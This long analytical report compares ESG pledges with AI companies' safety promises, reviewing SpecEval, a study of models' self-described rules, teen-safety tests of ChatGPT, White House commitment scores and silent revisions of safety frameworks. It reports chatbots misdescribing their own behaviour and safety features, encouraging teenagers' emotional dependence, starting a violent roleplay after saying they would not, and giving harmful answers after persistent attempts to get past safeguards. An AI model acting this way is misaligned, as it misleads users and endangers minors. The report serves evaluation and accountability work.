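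The European Commission's *Screening of websites for 'greenwashing'* (2021) summarises a joint check of company websites by consumer authorities. After a broad first screening, the authorities examined 344 claims that looked dubious. They had reason to believe that 42% were exaggerated, false or deceptive, and in 59% of cases the trader offered no easily accessible evidence. The press release was headlined as finding that half of green claims lack evidence, but the authorities had examined only claims that already looked dubious. The Luxembourg news site Delano reported that a parallel check led by the UK's competition authority found potentially misleading tactics on four in ten of almost 500 sites.

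### Do pledges attract companies with poor records?

If a pledge has no entry test and no penalties, every company that joins gets the same credit. Companies with the worst reputations gain the most from this, so economists expect them to be the most eager to join.

The best-studied example is Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. The association required members to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The programme required no outside check until the 2000s. When King and Lenox studied it in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000),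 the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

King and Lenox used Toxic Release Inventory data on 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction. In 1990, companies that polluted more than predicted for their size and sector were more likely to be in the programme. Companies that were larger, had well-known names or operated in dirtier sectors were also more likely to be in it.

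This does not quite show that the pledge attracted polluters, because Responsible Care was a condition of belonging to the trade association and most of the 1990 members already belonged when the programme began. Later joiners are a better test. Membership in the sample grew from 130 companies to 160 by 1996, and King and Lenox found little difference between newcomers and existing members, and no sign that dirty companies rushed to join.

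In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives of large US companies, published a statement in which the heads of 181 companies committed to serve workers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 of the signatories with other companies, weighted to resemble them in size, industry and other characteristics. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have a violation on record in 2018 or 2020. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 points for environmental violations. Signatories also emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue.

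The gap did not narrow after the companies signed. That test compares 2018 with 2020, and a second version runs only to 2021, so neither could pick up slower changes. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how often they paid out in major lawsuits over wages or discrimination. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite earlier research that found most chief executives had signed without asking their boards, which suggests that few companies planned to change much.

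Another 59 companies signed after the statement came out, and their records were no worse than those of non-signatories, though the group is too small to support a firm conclusion. By contrast, later members of Responsible Care resembled its founders. The founders of both pledges had worse records than comparable companies outside them. A likely explanation is that industries write pledges when they are under public pressure, and the companies under the most pressure lead the writing.

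Investors also have a pledge, the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment. *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Krüger, Gibson Brandon and colleagues, 2022) compared the ESG scores of the shares that signatories and non-signatories held. Outside the United States, signatories held shares with better scores. US signatories held shares with no better scores than non-signatories did, and with worse scores if they had joined late, served retail customers or recently had poor returns. The companies they invested in did not improve their scores afterwards. The results for late joiners fit the idea that a pledge attracts poor performers once it becomes good marketing. But signatories in other countries held better-scoring shares, so poor performers do not always dominate the membership.

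### Process claims and outcomes

The Responsible Care codes required companies to adopt certain practices but set no limits on pollution. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

King and Lenox found no evidence that members cut their pollution faster than non-members. But companies chose whether to join, so a simple comparison might understate the programme's effect. If companies that found it hard to reduce pollution joined to get help, members would lag behind even if the help worked.

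Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by using the fact that a whole company joins the programme but each plant has its own emissions. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Following the Responsible Care codes then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join, but the pressure does not directly affect emissions from a Dow plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana are cleaner when their owners have joined for reasons like this, the programme is probably the cause. The method would mislead if companies routinely transferred cleaner technology between plants, and the researchers ran statistical tests for that problem.

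The researchers studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee relative to comparable plants. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per employee rose by 7% to 9% relative to non-members. The average for all plants was falling by about 6% a year, so joining would have cancelled roughly a year of progress. The researchers concluded that companies that had more difficulty cutting pollution were more likely to join.

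The same programme did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents. One plausible reason for the difference is that accidents harm the company itself, while routine emissions mostly harm its neighbours. An explosion destroys the company's plant and injures its workers, so a company that learns how to prevent one has good reason to act. A process code may therefore work where a company already wants the outcome but doesn't know how to achieve it.

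Responsible Care made third-party certification mandatory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) compared members and non-members across 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant change in accidents from certification. Accidents are rare, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect, but the certifiers checked management systems rather than results.

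The programme may have helped the industry even where it did not help the neighbours. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other chemical companies more after a major industry crisis, then less after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Outsiders seem to have given companies some credit for being members.

The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports that its members' rates of recordable injury and illness fell by more than 24% between 2017 and 2024. This is a better kind of claim than a list of management practices because it describes an outcome. But it does not show that the programme caused the fall unless non-members improved less over the same period.

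### ESG funds and the scores behind them

Funds with an ESG label can also be compared directly with ordinary funds, because the same asset manager usually sells both. *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2022) compared 147 US funds that described themselves as ESG-oriented with 2,428 other funds from the same managers in the same years, from 2010 to 2018.

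Each fund's score was the share of its money in companies that had broken the law that year. A fund with $10 in companies that committed labour violations and $30 in companies that did not would score 0.25. On average, about 37% of a fund's money was in companies with a labour violation, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher for ESG funds. For consumer protection violations, the average was 13%, and the share was 2.3 points lower for ESG funds. The rate of environmental violations did not differ significantly, though the penalties were larger for companies in ESG funds. ESG funds also held companies with higher indirect emissions, charged higher fees and earned lower returns.

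These differences are fairly small, and company size may explain part of them, because a company with 500 workplaces has more chances to be fined than one with five. The main analysis adjusts for features of the funds and for their holdings in industries such as technology and oil, but not for the size of the companies they hold. The results still count against the label, because a buyer would expect an ESG fund to be clearly better than comparable ordinary funds, and on most measures it was not.

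Raghunandan and Rajgopal read the prospectuses of the 25 largest ESG funds and found that 22 gave ESG issues as a reason to buy or avoid shares without tying them to financial returns. This weakens the defence that ESG funds aim only to avoid companies whose environmental or social problems threaten profits.

The ESG funds did hold companies with higher ESG scores. But Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that two widely used sets of scores tracked how much a company disclosed rather than its compliance record or emissions. A company with high emissions could score well by publishing a long report on them. The signatories of the Business Roundtable statement also scored better than their peers, despite having more violations. These findings weaken the good result for investors outside the United States, because that study measured responsibility with the same kind of scores.

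Rating firms also disagree. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found only a low correlation between the scores that different firms gave the same company, and traced much of the gap to firms measuring the same quality with different indicators. For example, one firm might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Averaging the scores will not necessarily help. Raghunandan and Rajgopal tested two sets of scores. Both were higher for the companies held by ESG funds, and neither reflected the violations. Two sources can match because they draw on the same self-reports, as with privacy labels and privacy policies.

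### The change in European law

Until September 2026, the EU dealt with green claims mainly through its general law on unfair commercial practices. That law bans false and misleading claims and requires traders to produce evidence if an authority challenges a claim, but it gives no method for deciding whether an environmental claim is true. Authorities therefore had to argue each case after the claim was in use, applying tests such as clarity, on which even the experts in the 2020 study had disagreed.

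Directive 2024/825, which applies from 27 September 2026, adds a ban on general claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can show recognised excellent environmental performance, for example through the EU Ecolabel. Companies also may not claim that a product has a neutral or reduced effect on the climate because they have paid to offset their emissions. They may display a sustainability label only if a public authority created it or an independent certification scheme backs it.

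These rules change the result for some claims in the 2020 study. The "climate-compensated" pasta that the experts passed would now be illegal if the compensation came from carbon credits, however well the producer documented them. A washing powder described as "gentle on our planet", which the experts had thought vague, held the EU Ecolabel, so its producer would have a good defence. Inspectors can apply such bans without measuring anything, which should make enforcement cheaper, but the bans address wording more than accuracy. Inspectors still have to investigate precise false claims, such as the one about 100% recycled bottles.

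In 2023 the European Commission proposed a second law that would have gone further, the Green Claims Directive. Its *Consumer protection* announcement promised common criteria against misleading claims. Companies would have had to support their environmental claims with evidence and have an independent body check them before publication. Opponents objected to the cost for small businesses. In June 2025 the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the final negotiations stopped. This left the EU with bans on certain kinds of wording and checks that mostly come after publication.

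### Applying this record to AI companies

The ESG evidence suggests that readers can learn little from an AI company's signature on a safety pledge if the pledge has no entry test, outside check or penalty for breaking it. They can also learn little about a model's behaviour from a published process, such as a list of pre-release tests, unless the company states what result would stop the release. Longer documents are likely to raise a company's transparency score, so raters should compare scores with measured behaviour before treating them as safety ratings.

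Some of these methods will be hard to reuse for AI. AI has no equivalent of the Toxic Release Inventory, in which thousands of sites report the same quantities every year. There are also too few leading developers for the statistical comparisons that worked with about 1,500 chemical companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost all companies usually adopt a programme at the same time, which leaves no comparison group. If every major AI developer signs the same pledge in the same month, researchers can't easily tell whether the pledge caused any changes that follow.

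Outsiders can check claims about an AI product's behaviour much more easily than most ESG claims. Anyone with an account can question a chatbot and record what it does, while a shopper cannot find out how much a factory pollutes by examining a bottle of detergent. But claims about what happens inside an AI company, such as how much computing power it gives to safety research, are as hard to check as a chemical company's account of its own management in 1990.

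## Promises about how AI products behave, tested

Outsiders testing how a chatbot behaves need a standard to judge its answers by. Some AI developers publish one, a behaviour specification that says how their models should act. OpenAI's, called the Model Spec, contains firm limits, such as a ban on extremist content, and softer aims, such as being "rationally optimistic". If testers use the developer's specification, the company can't object that outsiders made up the rules.

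### Grading a model against its developer's specification

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a five-step automated test. Its modest standard is that a developer's model should follow the developer's own specification, at least when a model from the same developer does the grading.

1. The researchers split the specification into separate statements. OpenAI's gave 46, Anthropic's 49 and Google's 23.
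2. For each statement, a language model invents situations in which the rule would matter. For the rule about rational optimism, one situation was a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. The model writes prompts for each situation, and the software scores them from 1 to 5 and uses the scores to search for better ones.
3. The researchers keep 20 prompts per statement, spread evenly across the scores so that the set draws out both good and bad answers. They check a small random sample by hand.
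4. The model under test answers every prompt.
5. A judge model reads the statement, some examples of answers that follow or break it, and the new answer. It marks the answer as compliant or not and explains why.

This produced 2,360 prompts, which the researchers put to 16 models from six developers. When each company's model judged its own answers, about 82% of the Anthropic model's answers followed its company's rules, compared with 76% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. These rates changed little when models from all three companies did the judging, which suggests the judges were not simply lenient with their own company's products.

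The three scores can't be ranked fairly because each company was tested against a different set of rules. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, a research chatbot, so a low score for a later Google model hardly counts as a broken promise to customers. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, also wrote all the test prompts, and the software tried them out on GPT-4.1 during its search, so they may be best at exposing that model's weaknesses.

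The scores are also out of date. The tests used models from the generation of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which their makers have since replaced, and OpenAI often revises its specification. Researchers can rerun the method on any model whose developer publishes rules, but the new scores would have the same flaws.

Ahmed and colleagues found the most serious flaw by reading the judges' explanations. One OpenAI rule told the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but to do so with a disclaimer, safety precautions and generic advice. Most models scored badly on this rule, and the judges had failed several of them for explaining how to perform CPR, which is what a person standing over someone in cardiac arrest needs. The judges applied the rule's wording and missed its purpose, so the low scores were not evidence that the models ignored people in danger. A company that saw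 these scores should rewrite the rule rather than retrain the model, because training it to score higher would teach it to withhold CPR instructions.

Another OpenAI rule said that refusals should usually take one sentence and never preach. The judges could apply it easily. GPT-4.1 passed, while Claude and Gemini models failed because they refused at length. Long refusals would hurt few users, but the overall score weights this rule the same as the one on imminent harm. A model that failed all 20 prompts on any one of OpenAI's 46 statements and passed everything else would score 98%.

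Scores for single statements are also imprecise. If a model passes 18 of 20 prompts, its true pass rate on prompts like these could be from about 70% to 97%.

### Rules that a model states about itself

Chatbots also describe their own rules when users ask. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tests whether four models behave as they say they do. For each of 45 categories of harmful request, Mittal asked each model what it does by default, when it refuses, when it helps, and whether a fictional or professional setting changes its response. Mittal also asked it to sum up its policy in one sentence.

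Another model then sorted the policies into types. A policy was "absolute" if the tested model claimed to refuse everything in the category, and "conditional" or "adaptive" if it named exceptions. Policies too vague to test were "opaque". Mittal then sent each tested model almost 12,000 prompts in fresh conversations, without showing it its stated policies, and measured how often its behaviour matched them.

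| Model | Share of behaviour matching its stated rules | Categories with no testable rule |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 13 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.25 | 0 |

Most of the violations came from models that claimed to refuse everything in a category and then helped. o4-mini scored best partly because Mittal left out the 29% of categories where the model gave no testable rule. The mismatch rate likewise leaves out company statements that are too vague to test.

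The low scores are probably too low, because the software recognised refusals by searching for 48 phrases such as "I cannot" and would have counted a longer refusal in other words as help. Mittal also chose DeepSeek-V3.1 to sort the policies on the grounds that it was not being tested, but it was one of the four models tested.

When asked how it would behave, DeepSeek-V3.1 generated text stating that it would refuse all requests for help with religious proselytising, but it never refused one. Helping someone write a leaflet for their church is hardly dangerous, so the mistake may be in the model's description of itself. No one at DeepSeek wrote or approved that description, so the mismatch is not a broken company promise, as a mismatch with a published specification would be.

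A chatbot may misdescribe its own safety features to users. In one Common Sense Media test, on an account registered to a 16-year-old and linked to a parent, with OpenAI's parental alerts switched on, ChatGPT told the tester that it wouldn't contact parents. A teenager who believed it would have been wrong about the product, even if OpenAI's own description of the alerts was accurate.

### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after launch

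That test was part of the most detailed check so far of a company's promises about a chatbot for children. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of filters, instructions and features that OpenAI switches on for accounts it believes belong to teenagers. At the launch on 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised new parental alerts about eating disorders, study tools that parents could schedule and reminders to take breaks. It also said the chatbot should avoid romantic language, should not lead teenagers to depend on it emotionally and should not suggest that it is conscious or has feelings.

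Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. Its Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same prompts again between 25 August and 28 September on accounts in the new mode. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts in total, split about equally. Comparing them can test OpenAI's vague promise of "stronger" protections, which must at least mean stronger than before.

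Some protections held in both rounds. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, but it answered as a boyfriend or girlfriend when a prompt only implied the relationship, such as "Are you cheating on me?" It generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. When a tester posing as a 13-year-old with an eating disorder asked for a minimum calorie count, it declined and repeatedly told her to speak to her mother and see a paediatrician.

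ChatGPT did worse at sending teenagers to outside help. Before the tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists marked 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts as calling for a crisis resource. The institute then recorded what ChatGPT's answers to those prompts contained.

| Content of the answer | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Names a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Refers to a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
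| Points to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Contains at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encourages involving a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Uses urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT made 74% of warranted referrals, which is the basis for the institute's headline finding that it missed more than one in four. But it had missed 23% before the launch, and the difference is about six prompts, which could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is larger and concentrated in a few subjects. The share of answers naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on drug and alcohol use. Overall, the evidence that protections became stronger is weak, and for depression it suggests they became weaker.

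The launch may not have caused these changes. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI could have altered the underlying model between the two rounds. The institute also did not measure how often its raters agreed with one another.

The institute requires products to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, and ChatGPT fell short of that on three of the five most severe kinds of harm. OpenAI had not promised 95%, so this result does not show that it broke a promise.

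OpenAI disputes the referral finding. A spokesperson told the news site Axios that the testing did not accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). The company said its own larger data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the same period. Both findings could be true, because more hotline messages might reach teenagers who don't need them. The institute saw some of this when ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 answers about ADHD, none of which called for one. Parents need to know what share of teenagers in crisis see a hotline, and OpenAI did not give that figure in its reported reply.

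The clearest broken promise concerned emotional attachment. Using accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, the institute sent ChatGPT 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up. The answers were mostly the same as before the launch, sometimes almost word for word. Asked its favourite colour, ChatGPT said "Probably deep blue" and added a heart. When a tester mentioned friends who thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." OpenAI's specification for users under 18 also bans first-person violent roleplay, even when it isn't graphic. In one test ChatGPT said it wouldn't act out a scene with a gun, then began the scene in its next sentence.

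OpenAI kept its promise about homework reminders, but ChatGPT still did students' homework, contrary to what parents would expect. With the tutoring mode off, ChatGPT showed a reminder in 91% of tests in which a student asked it to do an assignment. It completed the assignment in all 80 tests, compared with about 80% of tests before the launch.

Other disputes are about what OpenAI had promised. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats open in the tutoring mode, but the teenager can leave that mode. The institute counts this as a failure of a parental control. OpenAI told Axios that it had designed the feature to be flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. Its help page accurately describes Study Hours as a choice of how new chats start, but a parent could easily assume that a "parental control" keeps the teenager in the mode.

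The institute's finding that adult accounts stayed in adult mode after the user claimed to be 13 also needs qualifying. Its testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days. OpenAI told Axios that its age estimate relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, and that some extra protections apply in the meantime. The test ended before then, so it shows that a child could use the adult version for at least a week, but not that the estimate never works.

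OpenAI announced the eating-disorder alerts on 18 August but did not switch them on until 10 September, so parents who relied on the announcement went without the alerts for about three weeks.

The institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", and asked OpenAI to pause marketing the teen product. Common Sense Media discloses in *How we conduct AI risk assessments* that the institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including the makers of some products it tests, and says that companies can correct facts but have no say over results. Industry money would be more likely to soften a rating than to harden it, so it doesn't explain this one. The institute campaigns for stricter protections, but it didn't oppose the product from the start. On launch day, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* supported the idea of a separate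 experience for minors and asked for evidence that it worked.

### A second test with a harsher result

In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, reported that 41% of ChatGPT's answers to simulated children were harmful. ChatGPT recommended ways to self-harm and drugs that induce vomiting, and wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old, according to Newsroom America's summary of the group's release, *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

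Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes how the group got its figure. Researchers set up four free accounts registered to 13-year-olds, one each for the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada. From 13 to 16 October they asked the same 30 questions from each account, each in a new conversation. Ten questions were about eating disorders, ten about substance abuse and ten about suicide and self-harm. The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, including some that gave a crisis hotline alongside dangerous information.

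The testers then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the 71 safe answers, trying to get a harmful one. By the end, 98 of the 120 conversations (82%) had produced one. The initial 41% is more useful for judging OpenAI's promises because it measures how often a teenager gets a harmful answer by simply asking, while the 82% measures how often someone determined can get past the safeguards.

OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and argued that the group doesn't apply its method consistently across AI products. That is a fair objection to any claim that ChatGPT is more dangerous than its rivals, but it doesn't address the harmful responses.

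The group's result is hard to reconcile with the institute's finding, from about a month earlier, that ChatGPT generally didn't help teenagers harm themselves. The two organisations asked different questions and may have set different thresholds for harm. The group tested only free accounts, while the institute ran much of its testing on paid ones. The group also has a stake in the outcome, since it says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. To learn which result is closer to the truth, someone would have to score both sets of answers by the same rules.

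The group's figures don't establish improvement over time either. In 2025, when it was called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, it judged 638 of 1,200 ChatGPT responses (53%) harmful, Education Week (2025) reported. CommBox's *Fake friend* explains that the researchers sent those prompts through the API, the connection that other companies' software uses to reach the model. The 2026 test used teenagers' accounts with protections switched on, so the fall from 53% to 41% could reflect the change of method, a change in the model, or both.

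A November 2025 test by the Family Online Safety Institute found weak age checks and slow enforcement in OpenAI's earlier parental controls. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* similarly warns that this test can't show how the current product performs.

### Whether parents receive the alerts

Both organisations tested OpenAI's promise to warn parents, and together their results show more than either does alone.

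The institute set up more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account. Testers posed as teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour, and were explicit about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating from the first few messages. No parent account received an alert. The institute received four alerts in longer tests that ran for weeks. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch each came within an hour. The institute concluded that alerts depend on worrying conversations building up over time, not on how serious any one conversation is.

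OpenAI replied that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it later added this to a help page. The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for longer and others for less, but it doesn't say how many. If most had been linked too recently, the test is weak evidence of how the alerts work on an established account.

The group's test avoids this problem because its researchers left the linked accounts alone for at least a day before starting. The UK and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The US and Canadian parents received nothing, even though the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test.

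This is strong evidence against the institute's explanation, because the UK and Irish accounts had no history of worrying conversations and still set off alerts. The three-hour delay can't explain the lack of alerts in the US and Canada either. The remaining possibilities are that the system works differently from country to country, or that it responds inconsistently to the same messages. Brinsa reports that software first flags possible danger and a small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to contact the parent, so an alert can be stopped at either stage. Four accounts are too few to tell which possibility is correct, and all the institute's testing took place in the San Francisco Bay Area.

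Two of the four parents got a warning, although the group said that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. A parent needs at least one warning, not a separate alert for every question, and by that measure the alerts failed half the time, in a very small sample. None of the four parents got an alert about eating disorders, the subject OpenAI had just added, though the institute had received one a month earlier.

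OpenAI's wording makes this promise hard to break. The company offers parents alerts "in limited high-risk situations", but doesn't say what counts as one. In July 2026 it added alerts for accounts banned for violent activity and called them "designed to be narrow", according to an update to OpenAI's *자녀 보호 기능 소개* (2025), the Korean version of its page introducing parental controls. Narrow alerts let a teenager ask an awkward question in private without alerting a parent. But a company that publishes neither the trigger nor the share of crises it catches can explain any missing alert by saying that the conversation didn't qualify. Testers can, however, check OpenAI's target of sending an alert within an hour. The institute also found that some AI mental-health apps for teenagers phone a parent within 15 minutes of the same kind of disclosure.

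### What a failure rate on hard questions means

The Center for Countering Digital Harm chose hard questions, as the Reuters reporters did with Grok, so its 41% failure rate does not apply to everyday use. All 120 questions were about three dangerous subjects, and most teenagers ask about homework, music and friends far more often.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that teenagers have 10 million conversations with a chatbot each day and that one in 1,000 concerns one of these subjects. If 41% of those went wrong, there would be 4,100 harmful conversations a day, or about 0.04% of the total. The same behaviour sounds almost perfectly safe when reported as 0.04% and reckless when reported as 41%. For a parent worried about a child with an eating disorder, the 41% is closer to the relevant risk, provided that the test questions resemble what such a child would ask.

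The margin of error on the 41% is also wider than the roughly nine percentage points either way that 120 independent answers would give. The test asked only 30 different questions, each on four accounts, and the same question will often get a similar answer.

Hard questions are useful for testing a promise that a chatbot will never do something, because one counterexample contradicts it, however the tester found that example. They are also useful for comparing two versions, because a company can't attribute a difference to the choice of prompts if both versions faced the same ones. The institute's before-and-after figures are therefore better evidence about OpenAI's promise of stronger protections than the headline rate in either test.

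On the other hand, a high pass rate can hide serious failures. If all of ChatGPT's advertised protections were averaged, its perfect record on refusing sexual roleplay would partly hide the missed alerts. The institute doesn't average its ratings, because an average would "let strengths in some areas offset failures in life-or-death ones". It rates each harm by how severe and how likely it is, and a severe harm is enough for the worst rating even if it happens infrequently.

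But the rating can't show progress. The institute gave ChatGPT's mental-health support the same "Unacceptable" rating in November 2025, and a product could improve a good deal and still keep it. The Center for Countering Digital Harm goes further, saying safeguards must not "fail even once", but no sample of tests can show that a product meets that standard. A parent comparing products would learn more from a separate pass rate for each promise, along with the number of prompts tested and a full description of the most serious failures.

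## Promises about how companies develop AI, checked against the record

Companies also promise to test their models before release and to guard unreleased ones. Outsiders can't check these promises by prompting a chatbot, so they mostly read what the company has published and look for gaps and contradictions. Occasionally a company lets them see some of its internal records.

### Scoring the White House commitments

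In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses, and to report publicly on what the models can do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The White House created no way to check whether the companies did any of this.

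Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments' own wording. For example, a company passed the question on "empowering trust and safety teams" if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had enough resources or authority. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

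OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, and the average was about 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir has a zero in their text and full marks in their table.

The averages also depend on how the researchers treated promises that didn't apply to a company. The promise to watermark and label AI-generated images and audio had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no image or audio models got full marks. But companies that mostly don't build their own models could get zero for not documenting how they protect model weights.

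Some companies had published their own accounts of how they kept the commitments, and the researchers disagreed with parts of them. Meta counted its public reports on its models as sharing information with other companies and governments, but the researchers credited only the sharing of information that was not already public. Salesforce cited a programme that pays outsiders to report security flaws, but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems.

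A company that does the work but publishes nothing about it gets a zero, the same as a company that does nothing. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that the companies made these commitments publicly and had said they supported transparency. Their reply is strongest for the commitment on public reporting, because it is the only one in which the companies promised to publish anything, so a zero there does count against them. By the paper's scores, the companies passed 72 of the 112 checks (64%) under that commitment. Some companies could still argue that their models were exempt, because the commitments covered only models more powerful than existing ones.

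For the other seven commitments, a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the 53% average does not show how many promises companies kept or broke. Companies have the strongest reason to withhold details about security, since a detailed description of their defences could help a thief. Even so, for each of the three security questions, at least one company had published enough to pass.

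The scores can also be too generous. Meta passed the question on protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company's other conduct worked against it.

The AI Safety Index needs similar caution. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, uses it to grade leading developers. The July 2026 edition grades companies on the practices they publish, so a company can earn credit by documenting what it already does, and a good grade does not show that its staff follow the documents. ESG scores had the same weakness when they tracked how much a company disclosed.

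### Keeping a promise by changing it

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which names dangerous abilities, commits the company to test for them and sets out what it will do if a model has one. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for models that could help people make novel chemical or biological weapons. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" such people, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic says its models may give these people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it would have been hard to say that the models fell below the threshold.

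Anthropic disclosed this change, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on it. To find out how often developers disclose such changes, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected 43 framework texts from 12 developers, along with any explanations they had published of their revisions.

Zhu's unit is the commitment, any statement in which the developer says that it will or may do something. Each commitment in one version is matched to its counterpart in the next, and falls into one of five groups: kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved to another document. New commitments form a sixth group. A change is "material" if it alters at least one of these:

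- what the commitment covers
- the threshold that triggers it
- who must act
- how binding it is
- what the company will disclose
- what happens as a result

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change is announced. If the explanation mentions the commitment or its general type but not how it changed, as when a company writes only that "procedural commitments" are different, the change is partially announced. If the explanation doesn't mention it at all, the change is silent. The silent revision rate comes in two forms:

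strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Zhu counted 392 material changes across eight revisions by six developers. The companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 64% (252/392) if partial announcements count as unannounced, and 30% (118/392) if they don't.

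| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 86% | 62% |
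| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 71% | 25% |

These rates leave out the most and the least open revisions. Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, and Zhu counts those five as having no silent changes. Anthropic's largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, had no marked-up copy. Elon Musk's company xAI published no explanation for any of the four revisions Zhu traced, so they have no rate. If their 88 material changes counted as silent, the overall rates would be 71% and 43%.

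The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. If Zhu splits a company's rules on outside testing into ten commitments, one vague sentence announcing that the company has loosened those rules can count as ten partially announced changes. Counting by section of the document instead gives rates of 49% and 20%.

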